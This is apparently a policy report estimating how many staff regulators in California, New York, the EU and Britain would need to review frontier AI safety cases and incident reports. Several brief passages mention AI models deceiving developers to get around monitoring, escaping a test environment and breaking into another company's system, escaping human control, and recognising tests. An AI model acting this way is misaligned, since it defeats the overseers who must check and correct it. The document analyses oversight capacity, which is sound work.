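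The state does need to know whether the developer followed its framework, because a breach can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. How hard that is to check depends on the framework's wording. If the developer promises to run test protocol P before every release, an official can look for the results, but if it promises "thorough testing", the official has to decide what counts as thorough. Each developer therefore chooses whether to write itself a specific rule or a principle, and the penalty gives it a reason to choose the principle.

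The developer also has some control over how many reports the state receives. Its framework must explain how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer that sets a high threshold will file fewer reports, and officials who think the threshold is too high will have to argue for a lower one.

Incident reporting is harder to check than it looks, because a clerk can check only the reports that arrive. Anyone can see when a developer has released a model without the required report, but officials may never find out about an incident that the developer doesn't disclose. The definition of a critical incident covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Careful people could disagree about whether an event meets that description,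 so even an honest developer may decide that it has nothing to report.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report critical incidents instead of 15 days. Checking whether a report arrived on time takes no longer with the shorter deadline, but developers will know less after three days than after two weeks, so officials should expect to read less detailed first reports and more corrections.

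The EU requires more judgement from officials than either state does. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Because the law itself requires developers to reduce risks, officials have to judge whether a developer has made a model safe enough. Developers that sign the code of practice also agree to give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable. This report is close to a safety case, so deciding whether its explanation is good enough is close to a safety-case review.

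### Who would do the work

In California, OES receives and reviews incident reports, and the Attorney General, who heads the state's Department of Justice, enforces the law. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the department expected to need eight staff for this work. It estimated the cost at about $1.1 million in the first financial year and $2 million a year afterwards, including outside consultants, and said it couldn't do it without extra funding.

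Eight people each working 1,500 hours a year would supply 12,000 hours, enough for about 20 average offshore safety-case reviews. But the department was planning to hire attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, most of whom couldn't review a safety case for an AI model. Its estimate also included reviewing incident reports, a task the final law assigns to OES. The department may therefore need fewer people than it expected, and OES needs staff that the estimate doesn't include.

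From January 2027, OES must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and an update could change how many companies the law covers.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls the UK's AI Security Institute an internationally recognised centre for testing AI but notes that it "is not a regulator". Developers cooperate voluntarily, so the institute has no guarantee that it will see a model before release, hear about incidents, or get a company to act when they disagree about a model's safety.

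The European Commission has the strongest powers of the three. It can demand documents from a developer, run its own evaluation of a model, require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines. Those powers would allow a full review, including repeated tests, but the AI Office also needs enough specialists to use them.

### What putting California's law into practice involves

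*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should carry out SB 53. It describes the law as a way to deal with the dilemma that acting too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and makes them disclose evidence, which lawmakers can use when they write later laws. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims.

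The similar proposal by Schuett and colleagues included close oversight of developers, but SB 53 relies mostly on documents that developers write about themselves. Officials will learn little from a summary if they can't tell whether it is accurate.

Ziosi and colleagues list several choices California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents. All three affect the cost of verification. Covering more companies means more filings. Officials would need some time at first to explain and enforce a requirement for more detailed frameworks, but could then more easily check whether developers had followed them. Sorting incidents well would keep specialists from spending days on reports that a junior official could close in an hour.

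The report also recommends strengthening the state's ability to evaluate AI and ensuring that government is told about enough serious incidents. At present it may be told about few, because the legal definition mostly covers deception and events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition might not cover a model that escaped a test environment and broke into another company's system if nobody was hurt and the model hadn't deceived its developer.

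A broader definition would bring in more useful information but also create more work. If it produced 40 reports a year and each took 20 hours to read and follow up, the reports would take 800 hours, about half of one person's time. If five of the incidents needed an investigation as long as HSE's 1,114-hour inquiry into a refinery fire, the investigations would take another 5,570 hours, or almost four people's time. The workload would depend much more on the number of investigations than on the number of reports.

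### Proposals for closer review

California may soon require much more than disclosure. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) announced recommendations from a state agency advised by four outside experts. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. It could also order a dangerous model shut down immediately in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its successors.

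This plan would incur both of the large costs that SB 53 avoids. Officials would have to find out what a good standard contains, as they would for any specific rule, and somebody would have to verify each model several times. Auditors could do much of the verification, but California is only beginning to organise them. One new law, SB 813, creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, with the approval criteria due in May 2027, and another, AB 1405, creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Unlike the Illinois law, neither requires developers to have an audit. The governor has told agencies to speed up work on both, which they would need to do if testing became compulsory before 2029.

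The shutdown power adds a fixed staffing cost, because emergencies can happen at any hour. Keeping one specialist on duty at all times takes 8,760 hours a year, or about six people at 1,500 hours each, whether or not an emergency occurs. They could review safety cases during quiet shifts, but would have to drop that work in an emergency.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and recommended ways to close each one. Companies don't have to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. Nobody independently verifies their safety claims, and the government has no legal right of access to models and no power to halt a deployment. Britain also hasn't defined which risks are acceptable. The committee thinks Britain may need to combine several approaches, including targeted rules for known risks and a legal duty on developers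 to prevent harm.

If the government closed those gaps, it would have most of what it needs for a safety-case system. It would have to define acceptable risk early, because reviewers need that definition to decide whether a model is safe enough. SB 53 shows that this is harder than defining harm. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. But it describes the risk of a catastrophe only as "foreseeable and material", without a numerical limit like the one in ten million in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues.

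The government could give the new powers to the AI Security Institute, which already employs people who test models, but companies might then become less open with it. The committee wants to protect both the voluntary cooperation and the access to talent that have made the institute's work possible. A separate regulator could leave the institute's relationship with companies unchanged, but it would be trying to hire many of the same people.

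The committee also asks for stronger safeguards before irreversible releases, mainly of models whose weights anyone can download. A regulator can't provisionally accept a safety case for such a model and then withdraw the model if problems appear, so it would need to be more confident before release and would probably have to spend longer on the review.

### An open estimate of the workload

Suppose a regulator had to review a safety case for every major release. Its yearly workload would be

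hours = developers × major releases per developer × hours per review

Six companies signed the White House Accord. If regulators reviewed six developers, each making four major releases a year, they would have 24 reviews to do annually. The shortest of HSE's offshore examples took 133 hours and the longest 1,110, so 24 reviews would take between about 3,200 and 26,600 hours. If each person worked 1,500 hours a year, the reviews would require 2 to 18 people, or between nine and ten at the offshore average of 593 hours per review.

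By comparison, checking the same 24 releases against a specific rule at 20 hours each would take 480 hours, a third of one person's working year.

The number of developers could easily be higher. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, and covering all twelve at the same rate of release would double every figure. The hours spent reviewing offshore platforms may also be a poor guide to the hours an AI model would need. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months, or 500 hours, on an argument about only one kind of danger from Gemini. SB 53 lists three: helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without human supervision, and escaping human control. If each took 500 hours, a review would take 1,500, longer than any of the offshore examples. Barrett and colleagues spent part of their time reconstructing information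 that a regulator could demand, so a regulator might do the same work in less time. But they didn't rerun DeepMind's tests, which would have taken longer.

The table shows how much the estimate changes under different assumptions. Unless a row gives another figure, each review takes 593 hours.

| Assumption | Hours a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 24 reviews | 14,232 | 9.5 |
| 6 full reviews and 18 that take half as long | 8,895 | 6 |
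| 24 reviews of 1,500 hours | 36,000 | 24 |
| 24 reviews, plus 24 reviews of internal use | 28,464 | 19 |
| 24 reviews, plus 144 half-length reviews of updates | 56,928 | 38 |
| 24 reviews, plus the regulator's own tests | 143,832 | 96 |

The row with 18 shorter reviews is the most optimistic. It assumes that each developer's first safety case of the year needs a full review and that reviewers can then reuse half their work for that developer's next three models. That much reuse is plausible only if the models are similar.

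For internal use, the table assumes that each of the six developers submits a full safety case every three months, though SB 53 requires only summaries. Reading 24 summaries a year at 40 hours each would take 960 hours, which one person could manage, but important omissions would be hard to notice from a summary alone.

Updates could add more work. Australia's offshore regulator received about six revised safety cases for every new one, and the table uses the same ratio. AI developers change their models often but replace them quickly, so each model may have fewer updates than an oil platform that operates for decades. A sensible regulator would define which changes need a new review, perhaps by whether they give the model new tools or weaken its safeguards. It would still need time to decide which updates met that definition.

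### Why the right ten people may not be enough

The regulator would need nine or ten staff on average, but its workload could be uneven. Developers may release several models close together, especially if they are racing one another. Ten reviewers can do about 1,250 hours of work a month, or two average reviews. If all six developers submitted a safety case in the same month, the regulator would need almost three months to finish them, even if it had nothing else to do. It could employ more people to shorten the wait, but some would have too little to do in quiet months. Using auditors or academics on temporary contracts would be a better way to handle busy months, as long as the regulator had approved them in advance.

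The reviewers also can't all do one another's work. Suppose each safety case needs 100 hours from someone who understands biological weapons, and the regulator has one such specialist. That person can contribute to only 15 reviews a year, so the other nine will wait, however many software engineers the regulator employs. Hiring a second specialist would solve the problem, but one may not be available.

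Regulators face competition for such people. For example, one of the Carnegie report's thirteen writers has since joined OES, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. These are only three people, and the writers include several policy experts.

Governments could also make the shortage worse by repeating one another's work. If California, New York, the EU and Britain each reviewed the same 24 models separately, they would need 38 reviewers in total instead of nine or ten. They could avoid most of this extra work by sharing reviews, but they might define acceptable risk differently. It would be easier to share test results and technical findings and let each government make its own decision. Developers would have to allow this, or the law would have to require it, because the findings would contain trade secrets.

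### Why another estimate runs to hundreds

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, concluded that a public body might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU. They looked at nine oversight systems in other industries, including aviation, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, and scaled the number of public staff in each to the size of the US generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. They expected advanced AI to need similarly large public teams because they thought it might be as risky as nuclear power or aviation, and because a few companies dominate it.

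They call this "only a first, simplistic estimate" and acknowledge that an industry's size doesn't necessarily match its need for audits. This is a serious weakness in applying their method to frontier AI. If the industry's revenue grew from $25 billion to $100 billion while the same six companies released the same number of models, their method would quadruple the estimated number of auditors needed.

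However, the number is larger mostly because it covers more work. Stein and colleagues include developing audit methods, collecting evidence, judging it and writing a report. A safety-case reviewer mainly judges evidence that the developer has already collected. Stein and colleagues also include audits of how a company is run and how well it protects its systems. They would let private auditors do much of that work under public supervision, along with simple tests that need no access to a model's inner workings. Public staff would be directly involved in the most sensitive tests, such as those of whether a model can help make weapons.

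Those tests take a lot of people. Stein and colleagues assume that investigating a single threat could require up to a dozen auditors. They don't convert this into hours per model, but if each of the twelve worked for 150 hours, a little over a month, one threat would take 1,800 hours. The three kinds of danger in SB 53 would then take 5,400 hours per model, and testing 24 models would take 129,600 hours. Adding the reviews themselves gives the 96 staff in the last row of the table.

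A few more assumptions bring the estimate into the hundreds. The 144 reviews of updates would need another 28 people. If a quarter of the updates also required repeating all the tests, that would take 194,400 hours and another 130 people, bringing the total to about 254 specialists. A regulator would also need managers, lawyers and other support staff. Stein and colleagues found that technical specialists make up more than 70% of the FDA's auditing teams. At exactly 70%, a regulator with 254 specialists would employ about 360 people.

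Estimates of ten people and of several hundred can therefore both be reasonable. Ten people could read 24 safety cases and question the developers, but they would rely heavily on evidence from the developers or outside testers, whereas several hundred could produce much of that evidence themselves. A regulator could choose something in between by repeating a few important tests, as Buhl and colleagues expect. If it tested one threat per model instead of three, it would need about 38 people for the 24 major releases, including the reviewers.

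Software might reduce these numbers considerably, since it can run many tests without a dozen people. But models that recognise tests would tend to increase them, because testers would have to keep designing new tests.

### Facts that would narrow the estimate

The number of releases is the easiest figure to find. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, including its release date. Anyone could count a year's reports and see how many describe new models and how many describe updates. The count would miss models that developers use only internally, so OES would need to publish the number of those separately, which it could do without naming the companies.

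Hours per review are harder to find, because outside reviewers have mostly examined single arguments or sections of reports. Governments could commission full reviews of four or five models and have the reviewers log separately the hours they spend learning how the system works, checking the argument, rerunning tests, and asking follow-up questions. The sample should include at least one model with a new design, because the longest offshore review was of an unusual vessel. The logs should also record each reviewer's field, so that a regulator could see which specialists, such as biologists or engineers, it was likely to run short of first.

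The same reviewers should then examine the next model from at least two of the developers. If the second review took half as long as the first, the six-person estimate would look realistic. If it took just as long, a regulator would have to budget as much for every release as for a developer's first.

The number of staff needed depends most on how much testing the regulator does itself. Doubling the number of developers would raise it from about 10 to 19, but having the regulator run all the tests would raise it to 96. If reviewers in a trial repeated all of a developer's tests on one model and found nothing that a small selection would have missed, the regulator could test less on later models. It should still repeat the full set from time to time, because developers would know which tests it usually skipped.
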